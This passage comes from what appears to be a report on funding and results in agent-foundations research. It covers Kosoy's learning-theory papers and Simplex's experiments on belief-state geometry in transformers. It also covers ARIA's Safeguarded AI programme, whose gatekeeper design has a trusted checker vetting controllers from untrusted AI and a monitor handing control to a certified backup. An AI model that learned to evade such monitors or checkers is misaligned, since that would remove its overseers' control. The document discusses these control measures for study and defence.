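The sequence papers belong to a different part of the agenda. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) gives fast algorithms that make few mistakes when predicting highly repetitive sequences. One measure of repetitiveness is the length of the shortest set of instructions that builds the sequence by joining earlier pieces. For example, doubling "01" twenty times takes about twenty instructions and produces over two million symbols. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) covers related measures and uses hypotheses that allow several labels, as in ambiguous learning. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) studies the trade-off between the efficiency of such a predictor and the variety of sequences it can handle.

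In the nearly four years before the thesis, the programme produced a lot of mathematics but few results on how well an agent can learn. In the eighteen months from April 2025, it produced six papers, at least one of them refereed. Each of ARIA's two topics has a substantial paper. This is what the underinvestment explanation predicts, and it is more encouraging than the history of natural latents.

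Several things weaken the comparison. Kosoy had written formal papers before 2020, including one in 2017 on forecasting with incomplete models, so part of the change is a return from forum posts to papers. The thesis had already set up the bandit problem and proved a bound of the right order before ARIA's money could have made much difference. The general theory appeared at most about a year after ARIA's programme began, which suggests some of the work was already under way. Other funders also supported the group throughout. The money probably helped two people keep working full time and finish what they had started, but the public record can't show how much later the same theorems would have come without it.

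The use of AI makes the 2026 output even harder to interpret. Language models improved the bound and drafted much of the October paper's appendix, but GPT-6 Astra started from a problem and notes that someone had spent months working out.

### What remains open

The theorems so far cover agents that face a fixed list of partial hypotheses in repeated episodes. No one has found a fast algorithm with √T regret for the general episodic problem, even with finitely many states and actions. Appel and Kosoy posed this problem in 2025, and Kosoy and Pathak hope their methods might extend to it. The upper and lower bounds in the general theory also do not yet match.

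Kosoy's Manifund request lists three larger areas. One is compositional learning, the study of how an agent can learn much faster by exploiting the way complicated patterns are built from simpler ones. The sequence papers are a start on this. Another is metacognition, the study of agents that reason about their own reasoning. She hopes it will explain how to handle uncertainty about mathematics and avoid traps. The last is the behaviour of several learning agents together, including the grain of truth problem. Partial hypotheses look promising there because one agent need not describe the other's whole strategy, but no one has yet proved a general theorem that two such agents will learn to do well against each other.

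In the original form of physicalism, an agent can never prefer that fewer computations take place, so it cannot regard any experience as worse than none, whereas most people can. This is a problem for the agenda's main candidate for a safe design, which Kosoy calls physicalist superimitation. That design would have an AI work out what its user values and act on it, so the theory must first be able to represent those values.

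## Computational mechanics of transformers: predictions that could be checked

Computational mechanics implies that a particular shape should appear in the activity of a trained transformer, and anyone can test this by training a small one. This makes it easier to check than theorems about natural latents or infra-Bayesian regret, which can be correct without describing any network that anyone has built. Most of the computational mechanics work on transformers comes from Simplex, an organisation that Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a theoretical physicist, founded in 2024.

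### Hidden Markov models and belief states

A hidden Markov model is a process with internal states that an observer cannot see. At each step it emits a symbol, or token, and either stays in its current state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Someone who knows these probabilities but sees only the tokens can rarely be sure of the current state, but they can assign a probability to each state. This distribution is their belief state, and it contains everything in the past tokens that helps to predict future ones.

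Each token x has a matrix T(x). The entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. To update a belief η, written as a row of probabilities, the observer multiplies it by the matrix for the token they have just seen and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1:

η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

Simplex's usual test process, Mess3, has three states and the tokens A, B and C. It stays in the same state 90% of the time. State 1 emits A about 77% of the time, and states 2 and 3 do the same with B and C. This is the matrix for A:

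| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| State 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| State 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

Before the first token, the observer gives each state a probability of one third. If the first token is A, multiplying by the matrix gives (0.283, 0.025, 0.025). The sum is one third, the probability of seeing A, and dividing by it gives the new belief, (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If B follows, the belief becomes about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The same two tokens in the opposite order give (0.59, 0.36, 0.05), because the later token is better evidence about the current state.

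Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Each token moves every point of the triangle according to a fixed rule. The rule for A squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller one towards the first corner, with about 35% of the area, and B and C do the same at the other corners. So after one token, the belief lies in one of three smaller triangles. The next token squeezes all three towards a corner again, so each of the three triangles contains three smaller ones, and so on. The latest token determines which large triangle the belief is in, and the token before it determines which smaller triangle inside that one. The 59,049 possible sequences of ten tokens therefore produce a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

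### The 2024 experiment

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (NeurIPS 2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested whether a transformer develops this pattern even though it isn't visible in strings like ABABCAB. They generated text from Mess3 and trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token from up to ten earlier ones, without ever showing it the hidden states or the correct beliefs. Its residual stream, the running record that each layer reads and adds to, had 64 numbers at each position.

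They then worked out the correct belief for every possible input and used linear regression to look for it in the final layer, estimating each of the three probabilities as a weighted sum of the 64 activations. The recovered points formed the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of 0.0004, or an error of roughly 0.02 in a probability.

A regression with 64 inputs might produce almost any shape, so Shai and colleagues fitted theirs on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, where the error was similar. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each set of inputs was paired with the wrong belief, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved along with the network's predictions.

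Mess3 is nevertheless an easier test than it looks. Its matrices imply that the probability of A coming next is 0.114 + 0.659 × (the probability of state 1), and the same formula holds for B and C with the other two states. The belief is therefore a rescaled version of the next-token prediction, which the network has to compute anyway. The network need not store that prediction in a form that linear regression can read, so the result is not trivial, but it does not show that the network tracks anything beyond that prediction.

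A second process does test this. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a good predictor must retain it because the third depends on both. This process has 36 belief states. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between these belief states closely (R² of 0.95), and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31). However, the geometry did not appear in any one layer, only in all the layers combined. The theory allows this, since the last layer can discard what the next prediction doesn't need, but it did not predict where the geometry would be.

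The experiment did not show that the network uses these representations or how it computes them. The theory also does not require them to be linear. At a hackathon in June 2024, Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it perfectly solved the task with the three bits without representing the beliefs linearly.

### What followed

Bayesian updating takes one token at a time, whereas a transformer processes all positions in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, by Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, examines how transformers get round this. An attention head, the part that moves information between positions, can only add up contributions from earlier positions, and each contribution must be computed without using the tokens in between. Imposing this restriction on the updating equations gives a different fractal,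 which should appear after the first attention layer, before the next stage of processing corrects it. With the matrices above, a token's contribution should shrink by 15% for each further step back. A later version appeared at ICML 2025, another leading machine-learning conference.

*Simplex Progress Report* (Shai, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) summarised that paper and two others. The predicted shapes matched the activity after the first attention layer well, though not perfectly, and the theory also made correct predictions about the embeddings and attention patterns.

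Another of the three papers explains why language models get better at a task as they read more of a prompt. If the training text comes from several sources, the network has to infer both which source it is reading and that source's hidden state. In one test, the sources were 29 coins whose chances of heads ranged from 1/30 to 29/30. If the actual coin is fair, an ideal predictor starts with the lowest possible expected loss, 1 bit per toss. After one head, it shifts its belief towards coins that favour heads, and its expected loss rises to 1.07 bits. After many tosses, the loss returns to 1 bit. Simplex found the same temporary rise in trained networks. The rise was larger when training included more coins, so a network's behaviour on one task depended on which other tasks it had learned.

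The last of the three papers used processes that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate, although a single quantum bit can generate one of them. The networks, which ran on ordinary computers, learned the compact quantum geometry. Belief states therefore need not form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, a simplex. If the training data determine the geometry, two networks trained on the same data should have matching representations. This would be another explanation of shared concepts, besides natural latents.

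Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues addressed a problem the first paper had left open in *Transformers learn factored representations* (February 2026). The number of hidden states grows exponentially with the number of independent parts in a process, so a complete belief state soon becomes too large for any network. The researchers combined five processes with three states each. Each token was a number from 0 to 431 that encoded the outputs of all five, with no indication that there were five parts.

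A joint belief about the whole system needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs about the parts need 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activity, whereas a joint belief would have needed 135. The main network had 120 dimensions, too few for a joint belief, but networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results.

Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones. This makes beliefs about the parts depend on each other, so keeping them separate loses information. Every network still began with about ten dimensions and added more only later in training. Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in bias towards dividing the world into parts. The networks could also just be learning the strongest regularities first, which would be a less specific finding.

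### From toy processes to language

All these experiments used small networks and artificial text, and language may be quite different. In 2024 Shai and colleagues pointed out that a hidden Markov model can generate any dataset of token sequences if it may have infinitely many states. This makes the theory applicable to language but gives researchers little idea what to look for, since it is true of every dataset. Factoring addresses the concern better because it explains how a belief state for language could fit into a network. But the factoring experiments used processes built from separate parts, and no one knows how neatly language divides into such parts.

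The obvious check is to look inside a real language model, but nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so there are no correct beliefs to use in a regression. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched for the shape of the beliefs instead. It took 16,384 features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from one layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. It then grouped features that point in similar directions and looked for groups whose joint activity fills a simplex with at least three corners. On a small transformer trained on five known processes, the method found all five, but only approximately, with an average R² of 0.61.

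It found 13 candidates in Gemma. The corners of one seemed to correspond to first-, second- and third-person text, and those of another to instructions, promotion and metadata. But a group of features can fill a triangle because each is active in a different part of it, without the model representing any mixture of possibilities. Levinson therefore tested whether the position within the simplex predicts the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature does. He ran the test separately on text near the corners and text in the interior, and repeated it on three groups of randomly chosen features that had passed the same geometric screening. He also pushed the model's activity towards a corner and checked whether the text it produced changed accordingly.

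| Test | Candidates that passed (of 13) | Random groups that passed (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Better prediction near the corners | 3 | 0 |
| Better prediction in the interior | 4 | 0 |
| Better prediction in at least one region | 5 | 0 |
| Better prediction in both regions | 2 | 0 |
| Better prediction in at least one region, and steering that beat every random group | 1 | 0 |

According to a table caption in the paper, one of the random groups passed in the interior, but the numbers in that table and the text both indicate that none did.

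No candidate passed every test. The only one in the last row, the group for grammatical person, failed in the interior, where a belief divided between several possibilities would lie. Its second-person corner was also hard to recognise, even in unsteered text. The two candidates that predicted better in both regions were not given the steering test because their corners had no reliable interpretation.

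The contrast with the random groups is also weaker than it looks, because five successes scattered at random among the sixteen groups would miss all three random ones 29% of the time. Position in a triangle consists of two independent numbers, while a single feature provides only one, so position could predict better even if the group encoded two unrelated things. Levinson calls his findings preliminary evidence for belief-like geometry and thinks confirming it will require text in which people can reliably label the underlying state.

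Other researchers have begun to use the theory. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, a September 2026 paper, used computational mechanics to work out what an ideal predictor must track, and expected trained transformers to track the same information. But the theory gave no prediction about sequences held out of training, so the paper based its hypothesis about those on the transformer's architecture. Simplex likewise expects behaviour outside the training data to depend partly on architecture. The theory's lack of predictions here is a serious gap for safety, because many of the worst cases involve situations that training did not cover.

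### Prediction and agency

Even a complete theory of prediction would leave out what an agent wants and how it chooses. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, come closest to answering this objection. They model an agent as a machine that receives inputs, updates a hidden memory and produces outputs, all with fixed probabilities. Two such agents interact when each one's outputs are the other's inputs. If an observer's beliefs about the two agents start out independent, those beliefs stay independent, because the observer sees everything that passes between the agents.

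A transformer trained on the record of such an interaction represented separate beliefs about the two agents, and linear regression recovered both almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the network's belief about one agent with the belief that a different history would have produced. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to what Bayes' rule gives for the altered belief. The 2024 experiment lacked this causal evidence, although the method did not work for every process they tried.

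They also had up to five agents pass messages round a ring. With five agents, separate beliefs about each agent need at most 40 dimensions, while a joint belief needs up to 59,048. The networks stayed close to the separate version. In another experiment, hiding one agent's actions raised the number of dimensions the ideal observer needed from 8 to about 22, because its belief about one agent now depended on its belief about the other.

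This work extends the theory to several interacting systems but doesn't require those systems to have goals. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process with two streams of data, such as the weather and a thermometer, can be described as two of their agents interacting. Kosoy describes an agent as having goals and long-term plans, which excludes almost all of these cases. Belief states are still relevant to agency because an agent that cannot see its whole environment needs something like them to choose well, but explaining how it chooses requires another theory.

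### Money, staff and promises

The first result came before most of the money. Shai had spent over a decade in experimental neuroscience, and Riechers was working on the physics of prediction. In Mahalingam's *Understanding intelligence* (2025), an Astera Institute interview, both say they grew uneasy as language models improved. Riechers recalls that they "tried the smallest possible thing we could", and that its success led to Simplex. He also turned down a tenure-track post to work on AI safety. Neither seems to have needed a grant to become interested, and both moved to a problem close to what they already knew. This fits Myers's finding that closeness of topic matters far more than money.

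Shai and Riechers did need money to hire. In September 2024, Filan still introduced Simplex as a new organisation in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*. In a Manifund appeal that year, Simplex said it was "rate-limited by just being two people" and asked for enough money to employ two scientists and two engineers for a year. It had promises of $30,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a seed donation from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Astera then became its main known funder.

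| Period | People visible in the record | Known support | Main results on neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | Shai, Riechers and three co-authors from elsewhere | Shai's affiliation with PIBBSS, a research programme that brings scientists into AI safety | Fractal belief geometry |
| Second half of 2024 | The two founders | $30,000 in promises and a seed donation | Early version of the attention paper |
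| January to July 2025 | Five authors of the progress report | Astera | Papers on attention, learning from prompts and quantum geometry |
| February 2026 | Seven authors at Simplex | Astera | Factored representations |

Author lists give only a rough estimate of staff numbers, and the interview doesn't include the size of Astera's grant. At $150,000 per researcher-year, the rate used above for natural latents, seven people would cost about $1 million a year, more than twice what Kosoy's group spent in the year before its own appeal.

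Simplex set out a two-year plan in its Manifund appeal, so most of the work should be finished by now. It promised to explain how attention constrains belief updating and to describe learning from prompts in the theory's terms, and papers on both appeared within about a year. It also promised to benchmark sparse autoencoders against known geometry and to test the theory on natural text, such as a selection of Wikipedia articles. Levinson's study, which Simplex supported with a scholarship and computing resources, partly covers both. Simplex also planned to test whether a network that has learned the same pattern in two different alphabets can predict text that mixes them, but there is no sign of a published result.

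### ARIA's grant to Rosas

Public money supported related work at the University of Sussex, where Fernando Rosas's project takes a computational-mechanics approach to world models. ARIA lists the project among its theory grants. World models here are simulated environments, and the project aims to find efficient ways to build them for testing AI agents before deployment, according to Rosas's profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme.

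The clearest output is *AI in a vat* (2025), which acknowledges ARIA's support for Rosas and his co-author Alexander Boyd. It studies how far one can simplify a simulated world without knowing which agent will be tested in it. A simulation can discard any distinction that would never affect what an agent observes, whatever the agent does. The work fits the grant's purpose well, but it is theoretical, and nobody seems to have used it yet to test a deployed system.

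Rosas had worked on communications networks, complexity science and computational neuroscience before turning fully to AI safety, so he is the kind of established academic the field has found hard to recruit. PIBBSS also supported him, so ARIA does not deserve all the credit. He and Boyd also co-wrote both 2026 papers on factoring. UK AISI and Coefficient Giving funded them for the paper on interacting agents, while ARIA funded only their co-author Manuel Baltieri. The grant therefore seems to have supported researchers who later found other funding, which is a better sign than a single paper.

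### Did hiring speed up the results?

Simplex's publication record does not clearly show the acceleration that the underinvestment explanation predicts. Simplex produced three papers on neural networks in the first seven months of 2025, compared with one in all of 2024, but two of the three owed little to a larger team. A version of the attention paper already existed in 2024, and the quantum paper is by the two founders and one co-author. In the next seven months, when the team was probably at its largest, the main result on networks was the factoring paper. The record does not show that hiring failed either, because the factoring paper includes more experiments than the earlier ones and the newer staff may have unpublished work on large models.

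Quick experiments explain the early pace better. The 2024 models were small enough to run on any modern computer, and a wrong prediction would have shown up in the regression as soon as training finished. By contrast, nobody noticed the error in the first natural-latents proof until outside readers studied the proof closely. The June 2024 hackathon had eight teams of one to four people. One team found belief geometry in recurrent networks, an older type that reads one token at a time, and another found that networks with too little capacity learn a coarser version of the geometry. These teams extended the theory with very little paid labour because they could generate the data and calculate the right answer themselves.

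That advantage disappears with real language, where no one can calculate the right answer, and progress has been slower. Researchers have to build datasets with reliable labels, repeat the search in other models and layers, and compare the results with many more random groups. This work is routine and takes many hours, so a larger staff could help more with it than with finding the first fractal.

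## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: £59 million and a changed goal

The public grants to Kosoy's group and to Rosas both came from ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its £59 million budget would fund Kosoy's group for more than 150 years at the group's earlier rate of spending. If money can speed up mathematics for AI safety, one would most expect to see the effect in this programme. But ARIA changed the programme's goal about halfway through, and never planned to spend more than a small part of the budget on anything close to agency theory.

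### The 2024 design

David Dalrymple, a software engineer and the programme's first director, wanted to show that people could get useful work out of a powerful AI system without having to trust it. ARIA described the approach in an April 2024 call for proposals from theorists.

People first write a world model, with help from AI systems. The model is a mathematical description of the part of the world that matters for the task, including what the system can observe and do. People also write a safety specification, which defines what must not happen or how improbable it has to be. An AI system then produces a controller, the program that chooses actions, together with a proof certificate. A small trusted program uses the certificate to check that the controller meets the specification in the world model, and only controllers that pass may run. ARIA called this arrangement a gatekeeper.

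Suppose a hospital robot must never stray more than 40 cm from the centre line of a corridor. Let x be its distance from the line in centimetres, with a sign for left or right, and let y be its sideways drift per step. With a certain controller, the world model gives

new x = x/2 + y

new y = y/2

A robot that starts on the line with a drift of 8 is 8 cm away after one step, and 8, 6 and 4 cm away after the next three. The distance rises before it falls, so nobody can prove the robot safe by showing that the distance always shrinks. But another quantity does always shrink:

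V = |x| + 4|y|

After one step, V is at most |x|/2 + 3|y|, which is no more than three quarters of its old value. In the example, V falls from 32 to 24, 16, 10 and then 6. Since |x| never exceeds V, a robot that starts with V at 40 or less always stays within 40 cm of the line.

Engineers call V a Lyapunov function. Here the certificate is the formula for V plus a line of algebra. Finding the formula may take a lot of computation, but checking it is quick. A single check covers every permitted starting point and every future step, which no number of test runs could do. It also doesn't matter who found the formula, because the checker would reject any wrong ones that an unreliable AI system proposed.

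The guarantee still holds if passers-by can push the robot up to 10 cm sideways at each step, because when V is at most 40, the next V is at most 30 + 10 = 40. The model limits the size of the pushes but doesn't assign them probabilities. ARIA wanted to extend this treatment of ignorance to more general cases. A world model would describe a class of probability distributions, and the proof would have to show that the risk stays below an agreed limit for every one of them. The call recommended credal sets, the basic objects of infra-Bayesianism, as a starting point.

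When no controller can eliminate a risk, the certificate can be a function whose average value never rises (a supermartingale). Suppose such a function is never negative, starts at 1 and is at least 100 in every harmful state. The probability of ever reaching harm is then at most 1%, because a higher probability would push the average above 1. If the average never rises under any distribution in the credal set, the 1% limit holds for all of them.

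In the version ARIA considered most promising, a more capable AI system without any proof would normally be in charge, and the certified controller would be a backup for emergencies. In the corridor, a monitor could calculate before each move whether V might exceed 40 afterwards, and give control to the backup if so.

All of these guarantees depend on the world model. If a trolley can push the robot 30 cm and the model doesn't account for this, the proof is still correct, but a robot that is already 30 cm from the line may end up 45 cm away. An accurate model is much harder to build for a city or an economy than for a corridor, and ARIA's most ambitious goal was an even larger model, a composite of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. A global network of "safeguarding" AI systems would use this model to keep all other AI systems, and each other, within agreed limits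 on risk.

### Twenty-two theory projects

No existing language could express such models. Electrical engineers describe systems with differential equations, computer scientists with automata and statisticians with networks of probabilities, and these descriptions are hard to combine. ARIA therefore began with a theory part, TA1.1, which was to define a language for world models, specifications, controllers and certificates.

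ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards. It estimated another £1.9 million for a second phase, from September 2025 to September 2026. Together these sums are about 9% of the programme's budget. ARIA funded 22 projects, so each got about £160,000 if they shared the whole first-year sum equally. The actual payments do not seem to be public.

Most of the 22 are university groups that work on program verification, probabilistic programming or category theory, the mathematics of how structures fit together. Their projects have titles such as "Monoidal Coalgebraic Metrics" and "Event Structures as World Models". ARIA allowed only three months between opening the call and choosing the winners, but it still found more projects worth funding than it had planned for. This is evidence that money can attract qualified people, at least to mathematics related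 to AI safety.

But the titles suggest that many of these researchers stayed close to their existing specialities. If redirecting them costs anything like what the economist Myers estimated for biomedical scientists, £160,000 would not have changed their research much. To avoid paying for work that would have happened anyway, ARIA asked all applicants how their problem differed from what they would study without its money, and why. The answers would be very useful for testing the underinvestment explanation, but ARIA doesn't appear to have published them.

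### Success criteria and the promised document

Each team proposed its own problem and success criteria, and ARIA set no common numerical target. Some criteria were precise enough to write in a proof checker such as Lean. For example, a team might count its project as a success if it proved that a construction had three particular properties. ARIA also planned to survey the researchers confidentially twice a year, asking whether teams used each other's results, how well they collaborated and whether anyone outside the programme was excited about their work.

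The survey was meant to approximate each project's Shapley value, a concept from game theory. This is the amount a project adds when it joins the programme, averaged over every possible order in which the projects could join. A project would score high if it made several others useful and low if it only repeated another's results. This is useful to know about a theory programme, although a survey can only estimate it very roughly.

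The call also listed what the finished language should be able to do:

- describe many kinds of system, from differential equations and Markov processes to games with several players and large language models
- combine randomness with uncertainty that has no probabilities attached
- build large models out of smaller ones of different kinds
- state that one model simplifies or approximates another
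- check at least two kinds of proof certificate
- represent a neural network with 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box
- update a proof after a small change without starting again.

ARIA phrased nearly all of these requirements as things the language "could" or "should" do, so it would be hard to say that a language meeting only some of them had failed. There also appears to be no public account of which requirements the projects have met, or which teams have satisfied their own criteria.

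The most concrete promise was a single, dissertation-length definition of the language. ARIA planned to choose one lead author after the first phase and have the document written during the second. In May 2026 ARIA was still aiming to deliver a "reference definition", along with a library of results on combining models. In September, ARIA's *Funded projects* still described the dissertation-length document as the intended output. The second phase was due to end that month, so the document is probably late. The projects ARIA now marks as closed include Ohad Kammar's "Core representation underlying safeguarded AI" at Edinburgh. Its title most closely matches the task of defining the language, but his team may simply have finished its work.

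### One result: combining certificates

The theory projects have produced papers, and one from April 2026 gives a good idea of what the money bought. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, show how to build a certificate for a large system out of certificates for its parts. (David Jaz Myers, a mathematician, is not the economist Myers.)

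Checking a large system all at once quickly becomes impossible. Ten components with 100 states each have 10²⁰ joint states, but only 1,000 if one can check them separately. The difficulty is that a component is usually safe only if its surroundings behave. Assume-guarantee reasoning, an established method in computer science, deals with this by writing down what each component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. The component then has to meet two conditions:

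- If its state is safe and its input meets the assumption, its next state is safe.
- If its state is safe, its output meets the guarantee.

For the hospital robot, a state is safe if V is at most 40. The robot is guaranteed to stay within 40 cm of the line if no push exceeds 10 cm. If only a cleaning machine pushes it, and that machine is guaranteed never to push it more than 6 cm, nobody has to analyse the two together. This works without circular reasoning even if the cleaning machine's guarantee depends on the robot's, because each machine's output depends only on its current state. If both are safe now, both receive acceptable inputs now, so both are safe at the next step.

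Capucci and Myers noticed that the two conditions have the same form as the machine, which has one rule for updating its state and another for producing its output. A wiring diagram, which shows whose outputs feed whose inputs, can also be written in this form. They use this to prove in general that if each component has a certificate, and the guarantees inside the diagram imply the assumptions inside it, the whole system has a certificate. They also prove that a certificate for a simplified model carries over to the detailed system it represents if the simplification follows the detailed system's behaviour exactly.

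Systems that change continuously needed a separate construction, which handles Lyapunov functions. A small example shows how it works. Suppose two regulators have errors x and y, an outside disturbance a affects the first, and the first affects the second:

dx/dt = −x + a

dy/dt = −y + 2x

Take V = 8x² for the first regulator and W = y² for the second. A little algebra gives

dV/dt ≤ −V + 8a²

dW/dt ≤ −W + V/2

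The first regulator's error can push W up at a rate of at most V/2, while V itself falls at a rate of V apart from the outside disturbance. Half of that fall is therefore enough to pay for the effect on the second regulator. Capucci and Myers call the part that the connection uses up the slack. Adding the two inequalities gives a certificate for the pair:

d(V + W)/dt ≤ 8a² − V/2 − W

The total falls whenever it is more than 16a². If the disturbance never exceeds 1, the total ends up at 16 or less, which keeps y within 4. The true limit is 2, so the combined certificate is valid but loose.

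If V were x², without the factor of 8, the push on the second regulator could be as large as 4V, more than the first can offset, and the check would fail even though the pair is stable. A failed check may therefore only mean that someone chose the wrong certificates. If y also affected x with a strength of 2, the check would correctly fail for any factor, because the errors would grow without limit.

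The paper's own example of two systems in series seems to have two subscripts swapped. The inequality has to connect the first system's guarantee with the second system's assumption, as V/2 does here.

Control theorists already knew that stable systems of this type remain stable when connected in series, and Capucci and Myers cite earlier work that shows it. They contribute a common algebra for this fact and for similar ones about other kinds of machine, and leave practical software for later. Someone who wants to certify a power grid can't do much with the paper yet, but it addresses ARIA's requirement that models can be combined by feeding the output of one into another.

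Capucci and Myers acknowledge ARIA grants MSAI-PRO-01 and MSAI-PRO-14 respectively, and each leads one of the 22 projects. They also thank Mirco Giacobbe and David Corfield, who lead two others, and they want to extend their method to supermartingale certificates, the subject of Giacobbe's project. So at least some of the teams did talk to each other, as ARIA had hoped. ARIA lists the paper as further reading in its programme thesis, but this does not show uptake by outsiders. A six-month-old mathematical paper could hardly have much of that yet.

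### The change of course

The largest award in the original programme was for machine learning. ARIA planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the budget, to one non-profit organisation. The organisation would have trained AI systems to write world models in the new language, search for proofs and produce controllers that could get a certificate. ARIA had funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals.

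It then stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple gave the reasons on 28 November 2025 in an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*. Over the previous year, every new frontier model had been more capable than he expected, and tests by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had shown the same. He now thought that many of the abilities the £18 million was supposed to buy would soon be available without it. He told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that they would probably not choose any of the applicants. The technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed. Dalrymple admits that he had not considered stopping so late.

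This is ARIA's own account, and no independent assessment of the decision seems to exist. Later events support part of his reasoning. Lorell's machine-checked proof about natural latents, for example, came from general-purpose language models. ARIA's May 2026 call for cybersecurity projects cites a benchmark that tested whether off-the-shelf models could write programs that provably met a given specification. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but on only 27% of those in Lean. It is less clear that general models will learn to train certifiable backup controllers for physical machines, the more unusual part of the plan, because hardly anyone outside the programme has a reason to build such controllers.

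The £18 million went to tooling instead. In the May 2026 thesis, ARIA describes a database for AI systems that work on proofs in parallel. It would check each theorem before storing it, keep a record of failed attempts, and recheck only what a change affects. Other tools would help people review the specifications. This review matters more as AI systems take over the proofs, because the proof checker can't catch a mistake in the specification.

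ARIA also gave up its planned second round of applications to physical systems such as energy networks. It had wanted to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that was much safer than open access to a general-purpose chat model. It had assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, but now considered this false. First-phase projects could continue to their planned end. One first-phase team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

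Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann succeeded him as programme director. ARIA does not give the date, but it was before May 2026. Ammann had taken part in the 2023 conversation on how to strengthen agent foundations. ARIA said the change would not affect the theorists' contracts or funding.

The new thesis, published in May 2026, changed the programme's purpose as well as its parts. The 2024 plan was to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers that limit what it can do. ARIA now considers a timely international agreement of this kind less likely, and wants to make society more resilient by strengthening the things that powerful AI might attack.

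| Part of the programme | Sum ARIA planned | 2024 promise | State in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Up to £3.5m, then about £1.9m | One dissertation-length language definition | Papers, but the definition is still to come |
| Machine learning | £18m | AI that writes models, proofs and certifiable controllers | Cancelled, and the money moved to tooling |
| Physical applications | Not stated in the theory call | Deployable systems in particular industries | First-phase projects only |
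| Cybersecurity | £20m | None, since ARIA added it in 2026 | ARIA has not named any funded teams |

The programme has so far delivered little of its first plan, and it will never deliver some of the rest. It is too early to judge it against the second plan. ARIA could reasonably reply that spending £18 million on abilities that were about to become cheap would have been a waste, and few public funders would have stopped a competition so late. But stopping it weakened the test of the underinvestment explanation, because nobody will find out whether the £18 million would have produced the gatekeeper's missing parts.

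### The turn to cybersecurity

Formal verification has worked for security before, but only with great effort. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which ARIA says took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. An American defence research programme used verified components, including seL4, to protect an unmanned helicopter and other vehicles from hackers. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, is now ARIA's chief executive. ARIA is betting that AI can greatly reduce the effort such proofs take. In the November interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

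The £20 million call opened on 20 May 2026. ARIA wanted three to six "Blue Teams" to build secure software with machine-checked proofs, for roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one "Red Team" to attack it, for £2 million to £3 million. The work runs in eight-week cycles. A Blue Team builds and verifies something for six weeks, the Red Team attacks it for one, and the Blue Team spends the last week studying the attacks and picking a new target.

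The attacks are there because a proof covers only what is in its specification. ARIA does not expect proofs to prevent phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical eavesdropping on hardware. It estimates that the attacks proofs could stop account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

Applications closed on 1 July 2026. ARIA expected to inform the winners by 31 July and have them start on 1 September. It had not announced any names by the autumn, and promises only to do so "in the coming months". It may have signed contracts without publishing them, so the work may not be late. But these teams have no public outputs to assess.

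Blue Teams can still apply. The next cut-off is 31 October, according to *ARIA*, a notice for applicants from Innovate UK Business Connect. ARIA had already said in May that it would accept further applications until the end of the year, so the new cut-off is not necessarily a sign that the first round attracted too few good proposals.

### Whether this is agency theory

The 2024 programme was arguably partly agency theory. It aimed to represent a world that nobody can describe completely, which is the problem infra-Bayesianism addresses. Its language was supposed to cover games and groups of agents that each see only part of their surroundings. In the 2026 thesis, ARIA still asks for a framework that can represent both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, which no one can put a probability on. It also wants specifications that compare the risk of harm with what would have happened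 if the system had done nothing. Such comparisons need an account of actions that an agent does not take, as does the problem of the agent choosing between five and ten dollars.

The network of safeguarding systems would have needed even more, because each system would monitor the others, and its world model would have to include systems that model it. This is the old problem of an agent that is part of the world it models, and better tooling does not solve it.

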